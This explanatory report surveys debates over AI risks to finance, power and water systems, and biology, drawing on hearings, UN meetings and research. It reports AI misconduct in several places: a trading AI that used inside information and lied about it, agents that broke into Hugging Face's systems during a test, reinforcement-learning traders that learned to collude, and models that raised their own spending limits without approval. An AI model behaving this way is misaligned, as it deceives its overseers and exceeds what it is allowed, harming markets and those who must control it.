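# Governing AI's threats to finance, critical infrastructure and biology: the dangers cited and the responses proposed

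## Why finance, infrastructure and biology are named together

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) often base their case on three practical dangers. AI could disrupt the financial system, for example if many firms' trading programs sell the same assets at the same time. It could help attackers cut off services such as electricity and water. And it could help people without advanced training make a biological weapon. Much of the argument concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A growing share concerns AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction.

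The three threats have little in common technically. A bank run kills nobody directly, and a biological weapon needs physical materials, whereas an attack on a computer network may need only a connection. Speeches group them together mainly because of who would be harmed. Savers, households on a power grid and people who catch an infection have no say in how a distant company trains its model or how a stranger uses it, and the company or the stranger would bear only a small part of the harm. Economists call such harm to others an externality, and it is a common reason for regulation.

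### From the Senate to the Security Council

Officials have given the three dangers very unequal attention. On 16 May 2023 a US Senate subcommittee questioned witnesses including Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman to say which abilities of an AI model worried him. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Altman reluctantly described a model that can manipulate people's beliefs and one that "could help create novel biological agents". He wanted abilities like these to serve as capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. After the hearing he gave a reporter two examples of "scary" AI, pathogen design and hacking, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman speaks after congressional hearing on AI*. Marcus mentioned finance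 in only half a sentence. The official record, the US Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, shows that he predicted insiders would use AI "to manipulate our markets", but he was discussing persuasive lies and elections, and his concern was deception rather than a financial crash.

The UN Security Council held its first debate on AI two months later. According to the record of the *9381st meeting* (2023), Secretary-General António Guterres said attackers were already using AI against critical infrastructure, though he cited no cases. He also called the interaction of AI with biotechnology and nuclear weapons "deeply alarming". He mentioned the finance industry only as the source of a forecast that AI could add $10 trillion to $15 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, chose biological weapons as his example of misuse, because a system that helps people understand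 biology may also help them use it to do harm. Brazil's delegate shared the alarm about pathogens and poisons but thought it premature to treat AI mainly as a matter of peace and security, since its largest effects would probably come from peaceful uses.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the Senate a more detailed warning on 25 July. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) listed cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry "and especially biology". Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to find out whether current models could supply the harder steps in producing a biological weapon, those that require knowledge absent from textbooks and search engines. The models supplied some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated from this to a substantial risk that models would fill in all the missing pieces within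 two to three years, unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

That window closed in July 2026, so anyone can now compare the forecast with later evidence. The study was weak support for it. Amodei described the work only in broad terms and kept the details for private briefings. The study also examined what a model can supply, not uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with other available means, such as internet search.

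In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a joint statement, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They said they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and also worried about disinformation, but they did not mention the financial system or critical infrastructure. OpenAI's priorities looked similar. In a statement published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, Aleksander Madry, who led the company's Preparedness team, listed four areas of catastrophic risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, models that act autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

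Finance came onto the list for two other reasons, crime and the risk of losing public confidence. *Weaponized AI*, Shlomit Wagman's commentary for Harvard's Ash Center, lists financial harm alongside attacks on infrastructure and biological weapons, but the harm it describes is fraud. In its example, a fake finance chief on a video call persuades an employee to transfer $25 million, a loss that hurts one firm but does not bring down the financial system. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports on a panel in Dublin where Gill Whitehead, a policy fellow at Oxford University, discussed banking as part of critical infrastructure. She feared that people could stop feeling in control of their money, or that confidence in a bank could collapse and the government would have to step in.

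The Security Council returned to AI in 2024 and again on 23 September 2026. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) lists Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, among the speakers at the 2026 meeting. Amodei named two dangers, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*: bioterrorists who use AI to create weapons, and models that become too capable for their developers to control. He asked governments for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common testing standards, better means of verification and a system for reporting serious incidents. In reply, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulator and urged governments to build up their own expertise, according to Hürriyet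 Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

Biology comes up at both Senate hearings, at Bletchley and in the Security Council debates of 2023 and 2026. Hacking comes up at most of these meetings, usually in general terms, though Guterres singled out infrastructure. Finance hardly comes up. An omission from a diplomatic text is weak evidence about the size of a danger, and most of the speakers came from AI companies, universities and foreign ministries, where few people study bank runs. Still, "finance, infrastructure and biology" is not a ranking that experts have agreed on.

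### Large events and spreading failures

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single event that causes very many casualties or very large damage, and some laws set numerical thresholds for these. Systemic risk has two meanings, depending on the field.

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that trouble spreads until the system stops working. Whitehead's example was Silicon Valley Bank, which failed within 48 hours in 2023, though she noted that AI was not the cause. A small shock can be enough to start a bank run. Each depositor has good reason to withdraw, because the last in the queue may lose out, but together the withdrawals bring down a bank that might otherwise have survived. Depositors then start to doubt other banks. Something similar can happen in markets through herding, when many participants make the same trade at once because they follow each other or use similar models.

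In the European Union's AI Act, systemic risk means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, whether or not the harm spreads from one institution to the next. Help with a biological weapon from a frontier model would therefore count, though a central banker would not ordinarily call it a systemic risk. The definition would exclude a chain of bank failures that began with simple trading software, which a central banker would call systemic, because no frontier model was involved.

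The distinction between a large event and a spreading failure matters for policy, although some threats are both. A pandemic is a catastrophe that spreads, and a power cut may begin at one substation but do most of its damage by disrupting the hospitals, pumps and payment systems that need electricity. To prevent a single terrible event, governments try to find and stop the few people or models capable of causing it. To limit a spreading failure, they have to examine connections, such as how many banks rely on the same supplier, and how much loss each bank could absorb. Knowing who made the first mistake may not help much.

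### Misuse, agents and dependence

Harm from AI can start in three ways.

Misuse means that a person with a harmful aim uses AI as a tool. Clark and Amodei were describing misuse when they spoke about biology in 2023, and most warnings about infrastructure also concern it. Andrew Strait of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, said on the Dublin panel that computer defence has long relied on attacks being slow, costly and dependent on expertise. In the institute's tests, attacks are becoming faster, cheaper and less dependent on expertise. He added that the tests use simulated environments, which may lack some of the defences of a real network.

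An AI agent can also do harm by acting outside its instructions, even if no one intends it. The Bletchley signatories wrote of "unintended issues of control". At the May 2023 hearing, Altman proposed testing whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers, which many people then thought a remote possibility. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test that OpenAI was running. Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions the incident in its account of the Security Council meeting. Checks on customers would not have prevented the break-in, because the agents belonged to the developer.

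Another danger is dependence on AI that fails. A bank or water company may hand a task to an AI system, let the older method lapse, and discover what it has lost when the system fails. Bracy reports Strait's warning that the pursuit of efficiency with AI sometimes removes "the very thing you needed". Strait also mentioned shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without their employer's knowledge, which leaves nobody with a full picture of what the organisation relies on. Much of the worry about finance concerns this kind of dependence, and it is greatest where firms share a critical third party, an outside supplier such as a cloud company whose failure would disrupt many financial firms at once.

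People often conflate these sources. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the July 2023 hearing, recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), with the fear of pandemic-grade viruses, whether engineered on purpose or created by mistake. The remedies differ by source, even though the fear may be the same. A model that refuses dangerous requests offers some protection against a would-be poisoner but doesn't help a bank whose only fraud-detection system has stopped working. A single event can also combine these sources, as when a criminal attacks a supplier that hundreds of firms depend on.

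### Where someone can stop the harm

A control point is a place on the path from AI model to harm where someone can check or stop a harmful act. There are five, ordered by when the act would usually reach them.

| Control point | Finance | Power and water | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Tests whether a trading agent breaks market rules | Tests how well a model can hack | Tests for uplift and trains the model to refuse |
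| Access to the model | A bank limits what an agent may do without a person's approval | Trusted access: only vetted users, usually defenders, get the most dangerous capabilities | The provider watches for suspicious requests and closes accounts |
| Purchase of materials or entry to a network | A broker checks orders before they reach the exchange | The operator walls off its operational technology, the computers and controllers that run pumps, valves and breakers | Synthesis screening: makers of DNA and RNA check orders and customers before they produce anything |
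| The target | Banks hold capital against losses | Staff can run the plant by hand | Hospitals hold protective equipment |
| The response afterwards | The central bank lends to banks in trouble | Crews restore service from clean backups | Health agencies trace cases and distribute vaccines |

Action at the developer level is attractive because it covers every later use at once, but it is also easy to get around. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that malicious actors could build their own model, steal one, or repurpose an open one. Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so a user can strip out the refusals its developer trained into it. Guterres made a related point that year, saying that AI tools can be moved around the world with very little trace, unlike nuclear material or chemical and biological agents.

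This is why the middle row of the table matters so much for biology. At some stage an attacker has to obtain something physical, and a seller can refuse to supply it. For infrastructure, the boundary of the operator's network is a rough equivalent. Finance has a much weaker one, because the firms whose trades could feed a crash are already entitled to trade, and each order may look harmless when a broker checks it. Protecting the financial system therefore has to rely more on the target and the response.

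### The positions on what to do

One dispute over remedies goes back to the May 2023 hearing. Altman proposed an agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability. Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate particular uses, with the strictest rules for the riskiest, and to leave the technology itself alone. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that this could be enough, since the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud. Today's main positions are these:

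- **Binding rules on developers:** the law should require the makers of frontier models to test them and to meet safety standards, whatever use customers have in mind.
- **Financial supervisors:** the authorities that already oversee banks and markets should deal with AI there, because they can see the connections along which trouble spreads.
- **Duties on infrastructure operators:** governments should require power, water and similar companies to secure their systems, whether the attacker uses AI or not.
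- **Controls on biological materials and tools:** makers of synthetic DNA should screen every order, and developers should restrict the riskiest biological design tools, AI models trained on biological data that predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological material.
- **Defenders first:** dangerous capabilities will spread in any case, so the people who protect networks and public health should get the best AI early.
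- **Voluntary commitments and existing law:** company promises and the powers that regulators already hold are enough for now, and new rules could cost more in lost innovation than they save.
- **An agreed slowdown:** companies or countries should jointly hold back the development of more capable models until safeguards catch up.

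## Whether AI makes a financial crisis more likely

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, gave his fourth speech in a year entirely about AI in Milan on 16 November. *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026) warns of trading models that all react alike, algorithms that learn to manipulate prices, and AI agents that could drain a bank in minutes. Barr also said that, as far as he knew, traders were not yet using generative AI to trade autonomously on a large scale, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). People who study the question mostly disagree about how reassuring that remark is.

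### Alarm, doubt and where they part

Jón Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, makes the most general case for alarm in his slides for a banking supervision conference, *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025). In his account, every financial firm that meets a shock can either stay, by holding its assets or buying more, or run, by selling, calling in loans and withdrawing funding. If it runs and no crisis follows, it has sold at low prices unnecessarily, but if it stays while everyone else runs, it may go bankrupt.

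A firm deciding whether to run or stay can compare the expected cost of each. Let q be the probability of a crisis, C the cost of running from a false alarm, and L the cost of staying through a real crisis. Running has the lower expected cost when qL > (1 − q)C, or q > C/(C + L). If a false alarm costs $1 million and staying too long costs $9 million, running is better once the firm thinks a crisis is more than 10% likely. But q depends largely on what other firms are about to do, so each tries to guess the majority's move and make it first. Danielsson expects AI to make this calculation much faster and to shorten crises from days or weeks to minutes or hours.

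He adds that AI will have the least relevant data to draw on in a crisis, when firms need it most. By his count, a crisis happens about once every 43 years, so the data contain very few of them, and each differs in its details from the last. A decade of good performance in calm markets therefore doesn't show that a model will work in a crisis.

Other officials worry about cyberattacks as much as trading. Adrian, Gaidosch and three other economists and cyber specialists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) argue that AI threatens financial stability mainly by making familiar attacks faster, more frequent and wider in reach (*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, 2026). Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told the G20 group of large economies that the risks of frontier AI "will not respect national borders" (reported by Fitzgerald, *New AI models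 pose risk to global financial system*, 2026).

AI may not make a financial crisis more likely. If autonomous trading by generative AI is still rare, the most dramatic scenarios describe a market that doesn't exist yet. People also panic and copy each other without software, so AI adds to the danger only if it behaves worse than they do. Danielsson himself accepts that AI could steady the market, because a system that stays when a shock hits will buy while others sell. He thinks AI is broadly positive for finance, although it brings systemic risks that nobody understands well.

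So the two camps disagree partly because one is considering a possible future and the other the present. Those who are alarmed ask what would happen if most firms handed decisions to a few similar models, while the doubters look at what firms do now. Even if adoption goes ahead, a harder disagreement remains about whether AI would make firms behave more alike than they already do. The answer differs between the routes by which AI might contribute to a crisis.

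### Similar models that sell together

Suppose many funds feed the same bad news to similar models. The models recommend selling, the price drops, and the drop pushes other funds to sell because they have borrowed money or because their own rules limit losses. Potential buyers wait for the price to settle, so modest bad news can cause a large fall. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Barr described a version of this scenario in which traders rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. He added that a flaw shared by those models, or a false input planted deliberately, could disrupt markets in the same way.

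An example with invented numbers shows why similarity matters so much. Take 100 funds, each with a 5% chance of selling on a given day. On average 5 of them sell, however alike they are. What changes is how far a particular day can stray from that average. With N funds, a probability p that any one sells, and a correlation r between the decisions of any two, the variance of the number selling is

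Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is its square root. The correlation runs from 0, when one fund's decision gives no clue to another's, to 1, when all the funds always do the same thing. Each fund contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, and each pairing of one fund with another adds more in proportion to r. There are far more pairings than funds, which is why even a weak correlation has a large effect.

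| Correlation between funds | Average number selling | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 15.5 |
| 1 (one shared model) | 5 | 21.8 |

If the price collapses whenever 20 or more funds sell on the same day, independent funds would cause a collapse on about one day in ten million. With one shared model, all 100 funds sell together on 5% of trading days, or about once a month. If a better shared model cut the chance of a sale from 5% to 1%, the average number of sellers per day would fall from 5 to 1, but all 100 funds would still sell together, and the price would collapse, on one day in a hundred.

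The example exaggerates in one respect, since real funds were never independent. They read the same news and often hold the same assets. Danielsson points out that portfolio insurance, in which computer programs sold as prices fell, contributed to the crash of 19 October 1987, long before today's AI. Judging AI's effect therefore requires comparing the correlation it would produce with the correlation that already exists, and nobody in this debate has a good figure for either.

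In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve (2025) compared AI with people by having language models take the part of human traders in classic laboratory studies of herding. In these studies, each trader receives a private, imperfect hint about what an asset is worth, sees what earlier traders did, and then buys, sells or does nothing. Herding here has the narrower sense of ignoring the hint to copy the crowd. The models relied on their hints more than people did and herded less, which suggests that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But when Hansen and Lee explicitly told the models to maximise profit, they followed the crowd where that was profitable.

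This evidence supports the doubters, since it weakens the assumption that machines must copy each other. But it doesn't address Barr's main worry. The experiment gave each trader a separate hint, so models that relied on their hints behaved differently from one another. Funds that buy the same data from the same supplier and feed it to the same model have no separate hints, so they could all sell at once even if none of them watched the others.

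Danielsson thinks this kind of sameness is likely because a few companies dominate advanced AI (he lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek) and a few others dominate financial data (Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P). But two funds may use the same model and still trade differently, since they have different clients, instructions and time horizons. For example, a pension fund and a day trader who ask the same model about the same fall in prices should get different advice. Researchers could measure how much the advice differs.

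### Traders that learn to collude or manipulate

Sellers collude when they avoid competing so that all of them earn more. Human traders usually have to communicate to do this, which leaves messages that investigators can find. Barr cited research in which some self-learning algorithms learned to collude or manipulate prices without being told to.

The best-known study of algorithmic collusion in financial markets is *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Winston Wei Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji (2025). They simulated a market in which several well-informed traders each used a reinforcement-learning program, which tries different actions and gradually favours the most profitable ones. The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate. They still settled on trading less aggressively than competitors would, and earned more than they would have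 under competition.

Dou and his co-authors found that this happened in two ways. In some markets, the programs learned something like a threat. Each held back as long as prices suggested that the others were doing the same, and otherwise traded aggressively for a while. In other markets, there was no threat. The programs tried trading aggressively, lost money a few times through bad luck, and gave up the strategy too early. Because they all learned in the same flawed way, they all made this mistake, and as a group they profited from it. Dou and his co-authors call this second mechanism "artificial stupidity". It should worry regulators, because a ban on secret agreements does little to stop programs that only share a flawed way of learning.

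This simulation falls well short of showing that AI makes a financial crisis more likely. The programs were much simpler than a frontier model, and they learned over a very large number of rounds in a market whose rules never changed. Collusion of this sort makes prices less informative and trading more expensive, which costs other investors money year after year but does not cause a crash. It could make a crash worse if it left fewer traders willing to buy when everyone else wanted to sell. This is plausible, but the simulation was not designed to test it.

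Deliberate rule-breaking is a separate problem. Danielsson cites a 2024 experiment by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, in which an AI system with instructions to obey securities law and maximise profit traded on inside information and then lied about it. He concludes that the usual deterrents fail because an AI system does not fear prison or losing a bonus. He is right about the software, but the firm that runs it can still be fined, and its managers have good reason to care about such penalties.

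### Deposits that move in minutes

Barr was most specific about how AI could cause bank runs. Until now a customer had to order each transfer. An AI agent with permission to manage someone's savings could detect that another bank pays more interest, or that the customer's own bank may be in trouble, and move the money at once. If many customers used similar agents, Barr said, withdrawals could happen faster than the bank could raise cash or regulators could step in. Even a small difference in interest rates might start such a run, without any customers being frightened.

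Whether a bank survives a run by AI agents depends on what share of its deposits they control. A hypothetical bank has $50 billion in deposits and can raise $5 billion in cash within an hour. If agents control 40% of the deposits, and those holding half of that money withdraw it in response to the same signal, $10 billion leaves within minutes and the bank cannot pay. If agents control 2%, the same reaction removes $500 million, which is unwelcome but manageable.

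Bank runs are already very fast. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day in March 2023, according to California's bank regulator. Smartphone banking and social media sped up that collapse considerably, as BTC-ECHO's *Bankansturm in Minuten* notes, and AI agents would remove the remaining delay, which is the time a person takes to react. The case shows that fast runs are real, but also that people can ruin a bank within two days without AI, so the extra danger from agents is that a run could take minutes instead of hours. That may still matter a good deal, because a regulator can arrange a rescue overnight but hardly in ten minutes.

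*AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) reports the main reasons to doubt that AI agents will cause bank runs, which are technical hurdles and depositors' inertia. Many people leave their savings in accounts that pay almost nothing, although moving them would take a few minutes. An agent overcomes that inertia only for customers who set one up and let it move their money without being asked. Deposit insurance also gives depositors less reason to fear a bank failure, though it doesn't make a better rate elsewhere less attractive. In the United States it covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so ordinary savers risk little by staying. Companies with large uninsured balances have much more reason to run, and they are also the most likely to pay for software that monitors their bank.

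There is some evidence that AI agents are coming into use before controls on them are in place. Barr said large banks had found agents attempting transactions in retail customers' accounts, and the banks could not verify that the agents were genuine or that the customers had agreed. He did not name the banks or give any numbers, so it is unclear how common these attempts are. He asked for strict authentication, explicit consent to each action, technical limits on what an agent can do, and rules requiring agents to follow legal and social norms.

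Technical limits may be harder to enforce than they seem. BTC-ECHO, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that in a test by researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale, nine out of ten AI models raised their own spending limits without a person's approval. The models used digital wallets for a stablecoin, a token that tracks the value of a currency. A bank keeps the limits on its own computers, where they should be harder for a customer's agent to reach, so the result is stronger evidence about limits stored within an agent's reach than about bank accounts in general.

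### One flaw or one supplier

Adrian and colleagues are concerned that a cyberattack could disrupt many financial firms at once. An attack on one bank is a problem for that bank and its customers, but the other banks keep working and payments can be routed around it. Banks, exchanges and payment systems run much of the same software, however, so an attacker who used AI to find a flaw in a common component could attack many firms before they installed the fix. Payments would then fail at several banks together, firms that expected money could not pay what they owed, and customers who couldn't tell a technical fault from a bank running out of money would start to withdraw their deposits.

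The authors identify five structural vulnerabilities behind this:

- AI's hacking abilities serve attackers as well as defenders, and increasingly work without human direction.
- Financial firms depend on the same infrastructure and software, and on a small number of AI and cloud companies.
- Regulators have gaps in their oversight of suppliers, of firms' ability to keep operating, and of cyber risks specific to AI.
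- Poorer countries run the same software as rich ones but often have weaker defences and less access to the best defensive AI.
- Frontier models are improving faster than the tests, monitoring tools and institutions that should keep them under control.

Only the first and last of these are specific to AI. The other three existed before it, but AI makes them more dangerous by giving defenders less time to respond. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike's estimate that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they broke into to others on the same network. CrowdStrike sells protection against intruders, so it benefits when people are alarmed, but the downward trend is consistent with what AI models can do in hacking tests.

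Past breakdowns have also shown how an operational fault can affect markets. Adrian and colleagues mention an outage of TARGET, the euro area's payment system, in February 2025, and a technical problem in the Bank of England's main payment system in 2023. Both disrupted core financial services, but neither led to a financial crisis. Doubters can fairly say that the financial system has coped with failures of its most central systems, at least for some hours. It has not been tested by several such failures at once, with an attacker who keeps going while staff try to restore service.

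AI also helps defenders. Banks use it to spot intruders, isolate infected computers and find flaws in their own code before anyone else does. Adrian and colleagues doubt that this will fully cancel the attackers' gains, because good defence needs clean data and well-connected systems, and many firms have neither. They think AI is less effective against software written specifically for one firm. However, the small vendors who supply such software in poorer countries tend to be slow to fix it.

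A critical third party can fail without being attacked. A cloud company may suffer a fault, or an AI company may release an update that makes its model unreliable. A bank can repair its own software, but it has to wait for a supplier to fix the supplier's. EconoTimes reports that Boris Vujčić, vice-president of the European Central Bank, made a similar point about financial firms' reliance on a limited group of technology vendors. Danielsson adds that a firm may be unable to switch off a faulty AI system, because the work that depends on it would also stop.

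Even so, moving to a big supplier can be sensible for each bank. A large cloud company probably employs better security staff than a medium-sized bank can afford, and its service may fail less often. But as in the example of the 100 funds, sharing a better system can make failures rarer on average and still make a simultaneous failure much more likely. No individual bank has a strong reason to weigh that risk against the benefit of a cheaper contract.

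### Fraud and broken encryption

AI-aided fraud is the least speculative route to a crisis, since criminals already commit it, as with the fake finance chief on the video call. But a steady rise in fraud losses is unlikely to cause a crisis, because a bank can absorb it as it absorbs bad loans. Adrian and colleagues think fraud could lead to one through the loss of confidence that Gill Whitehead feared. Large-scale fraud could erode trust in payments, and a convincing fake about a bank in trouble could add to volatility in an already nervous market. The market's nervousness is crucial, because a forged video of a bank's chief executive admitting to losses might succeed against a bank that depositors already suspect, but would probably fail against a healthy one that can disprove it within the hour.

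The worry about encryption is much more speculative, but the damage could be greater. Banks use encryption to keep messages secret and digital signatures to prove who sent a payment order. Many common methods depend on a mathematical problem that is easy to set but extremely slow to solve, such as finding which two large prime numbers someone multiplied together. If an AI system found a fast solution, an attacker could forge payment orders that looked genuine. Every bank that used the method would be exposed at once and, to be safe, would have to stop accepting electronic orders until a replacement was in place.

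So far, AI systems have given more reason to worry about errors in software than about weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. The examples Adrian and colleagues give of flaws found by Anthropic's Claude Mythos model are programming errors, including one that had been in an operating system's networking code for 27 years. An error in encryption software can expose a bank as badly as a weakness in the encryption method, but a patch can fix the error, while replacing the method takes years. Banks and others have a separate reason to replace some of today's methods, which is that a large quantum computer could break them. That work has begun, and the US standards agency published replacements in 2024. The replacements rest on newer mathematics that people have had less time to attack, so a bank would be wise to make its methods easy to swap rather than trust any one of them for decades.

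### A fall in AI investment

AI could also cause financial trouble if its returns disappoint investors. Companies had issued $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for all of 2023, according to Schroeder's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026). The largest US banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers and related businesses, according to Federal Reserve figures reported by Mint (2026). Chipmakers and cloud companies also invest in AI firms that spend some of the money on the investors' own chips and computing. Barr said he was less worried about direct losses, because the debt was still limited, than about hedge funds with large borrowings that might have to sell quickly, according to TNOnline's *Fed* (2026). This danger is serious, but it resembles the telecoms boom of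 the 1990s more than it resembles the other dangers in this section. Safety rules for AI models would do little to reduce it, because it would exist even if the models were perfectly safe.

### What the Federal Reserve's survey measures

The investment boom also makes the most quoted number in the debate harder to interpret. In the Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 2026, 87% of the people surveyed named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50% in the spring, and 43% named cyberattacks, up from 20%. According to Mint, the survey had 23 respondents, so 20 people named AI and 10 named cyberattacks. One different answer would have moved either figure by more than four percentage points.

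The rise in concern about AI is large enough that it probably reflects a real change among the people the Federal Reserve talks to, but it is less clear what worried them. Schroeder reports that the answers under "AI" covered cyberattacks, complex financing and the chance that disappointing AI profits would drag down the whole stock market. The 87% would have included both people who think AI shares are overpriced and people who fear an automated bank run.

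The most common worry isn't necessarily the most serious one. Respondents thought cyberattacks and unsustainable public debt could have the gravest consequences, according to Habertürk's *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* records a similar result for cyberattacks in the earlier survey. Such a survey is a reasonable guide to what concerns well-informed people, and it can influence markets for that reason alone. It can't be used to estimate the probability of a crisis, because respondents are asked what worries them, not how likely they think it is.

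### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful missing number is the correlation in the example of the 100 funds. Supervisors could estimate it by giving many firms the same invented shock, such as a sudden fall in government bonds, and comparing what each firm's AI system recommends with what its human traders would do. If the systems agreed much more often than the traders, that would support the fear of herding, which now lacks evidence. If they agreed less, that would suggest Hansen and Lee's laboratory result applies to real markets. The test would have to use the firms' own data and instructions, since these could be what makes the systems respond alike.

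To track the risk of bank runs, banks could measure the share of deposits that agents can move without asking for approval, and how many of those agents respond to the same signals. They could start by counting the unverified agents that Barr mentioned. That share of deposits would support the experts in Crosman's article if it stayed low and stable, but not if it doubled every few months, even if no run had happened yet.

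Danielsson wants firms to report which models they use and for what, which vendors they rely on, and any sign that firms are shifting their risks or cash in the same direction. These reports would show where many firms depend on one supplier, but not how long a bank could operate without it. The only convincing way to find that out is to disconnect the service during an exercise and time how long the bank keeps running.

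## Whether AI lets attackers shut down power, water and other services

In the six months to October 2026, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and forced a British gas-turbine power plant offline for four days. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set in its lab* (2026) mentions these attacks in its account of a laboratory test and notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of them to AI. People dispute how much AI adds to what attackers can already do, and whether it could turn short local outages into long or widespread ones.

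### From the office network to the pumps

A power or water company usually has two kinds of network. The office network carries email, bills and documents. The operational technology network runs the plant and shows operators readings such as pressure or voltage. Few companies keep the two completely separate, because managers want production figures and equipment makers want to do maintenance remotely.

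An attacker typically starts in the office network, often by tricking an employee into giving up a password. The attacker must then find and get through a computer that connects the office to the plant, and work out what each controller does before any command will have a useful effect. There are shortcuts, because some controllers are reachable directly from the internet and some suppliers have trusted access to many plants. SANS, a security training organisation, warns that an attacker who breaks into one such supplier can gain leverage over dozens of operators.

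Interrupting a service is easier than damaging the equipment. If operators can't trust their screens, they may shut the plant down as a precaution. To cause damage, an attacker needs to know how the particular plant works, including how fast a tank fills, which valve relieves the pressure and what the safety devices will do. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) treats this knowledge as the main obstacle to sabotage. A command that floods one water treatment plant may do nothing at another, where a separate switch stops the pump at a fixed level.

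Even skilled attackers make mistakes when they target industrial systems. In 2017, hackers linked to Russia reached the safety systems of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and could have caused a major accident, but their software unexpectedly made the plant shut down, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, a Romanian summary of a Financial Times analysis.

AI could supply some of the missing knowledge. A model can explain a manual or the usual layout of a pumping station in seconds, but local details, such as a stuck valve, are in the plant's files or known to its engineers. The security company Kaspersky fears that these details may leak because industrial firms are asking public AI models about their technical problems, and the accumulated knowledge could eventually help attackers. That would require the AI company to train on those conversations or an attacker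 to steal them.

### When AI in the control room fails

Services could also fail without any attacker. In *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the US think tank Carnegie Endowment, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that power, transport and communications companies are building AI into their core operations faster than they are learning to manage the risks. The power may go out if a utility's AI-enabled control system fails, whereas the failure of a bank's AI model may result in a needless fraud alert for a customer.

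Suppose a water company lets an AI system schedule its pumps. The system saves electricity for three years, and the company stops training staff to do the scheduling. Then a drought pushes demand beyond anything in the system's data, and the system empties a reservoir that the city needs the next morning. Passwords and firewalls wouldn't prevent this, because the system has permission to control the pumps. Staff could step in if they noticed in time and still knew how. Pendleton and colleagues expect people to have fewer chances to intervene as AI replaces workers.

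They also point out that AI and critical infrastructure depend on each other, since AI needs data centres, which need electricity, water and telecoms. A power cut could therefore disable the AI service that a grid operator relies on to restore power.

This worry rests mainly on an analogy with the internet. Utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since, and Pendleton and colleagues see the same pattern in the adoption of AI. The comparison is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often AI control systems fail, or whether they fail more often than the people and older software they replace. Operators can limit the danger by letting AI advise but not act. Nozomi Networks, which sells security for industrial systems, expects the most progress from companies that expand their use of AI without giving it more authority than their controls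 can support.

### Is expertise what holds attackers back?

People alarmed about attacks think AI is removing the need for specialists. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* that experts think AI hasn't fundamentally changed how attackers break in, but has cut the time and expertise they need to understand specialised equipment. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks said attackers might once have had to obtain the devices or pore over technical manuals.

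Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, expects cyberattacks on operational technology to kill people. According to Adevărul, he is thinking of groups like those that attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016. They have collected years of knowledge about how such systems behave, and he believes giving that knowledge to an AI model would let them attack on a larger scale.

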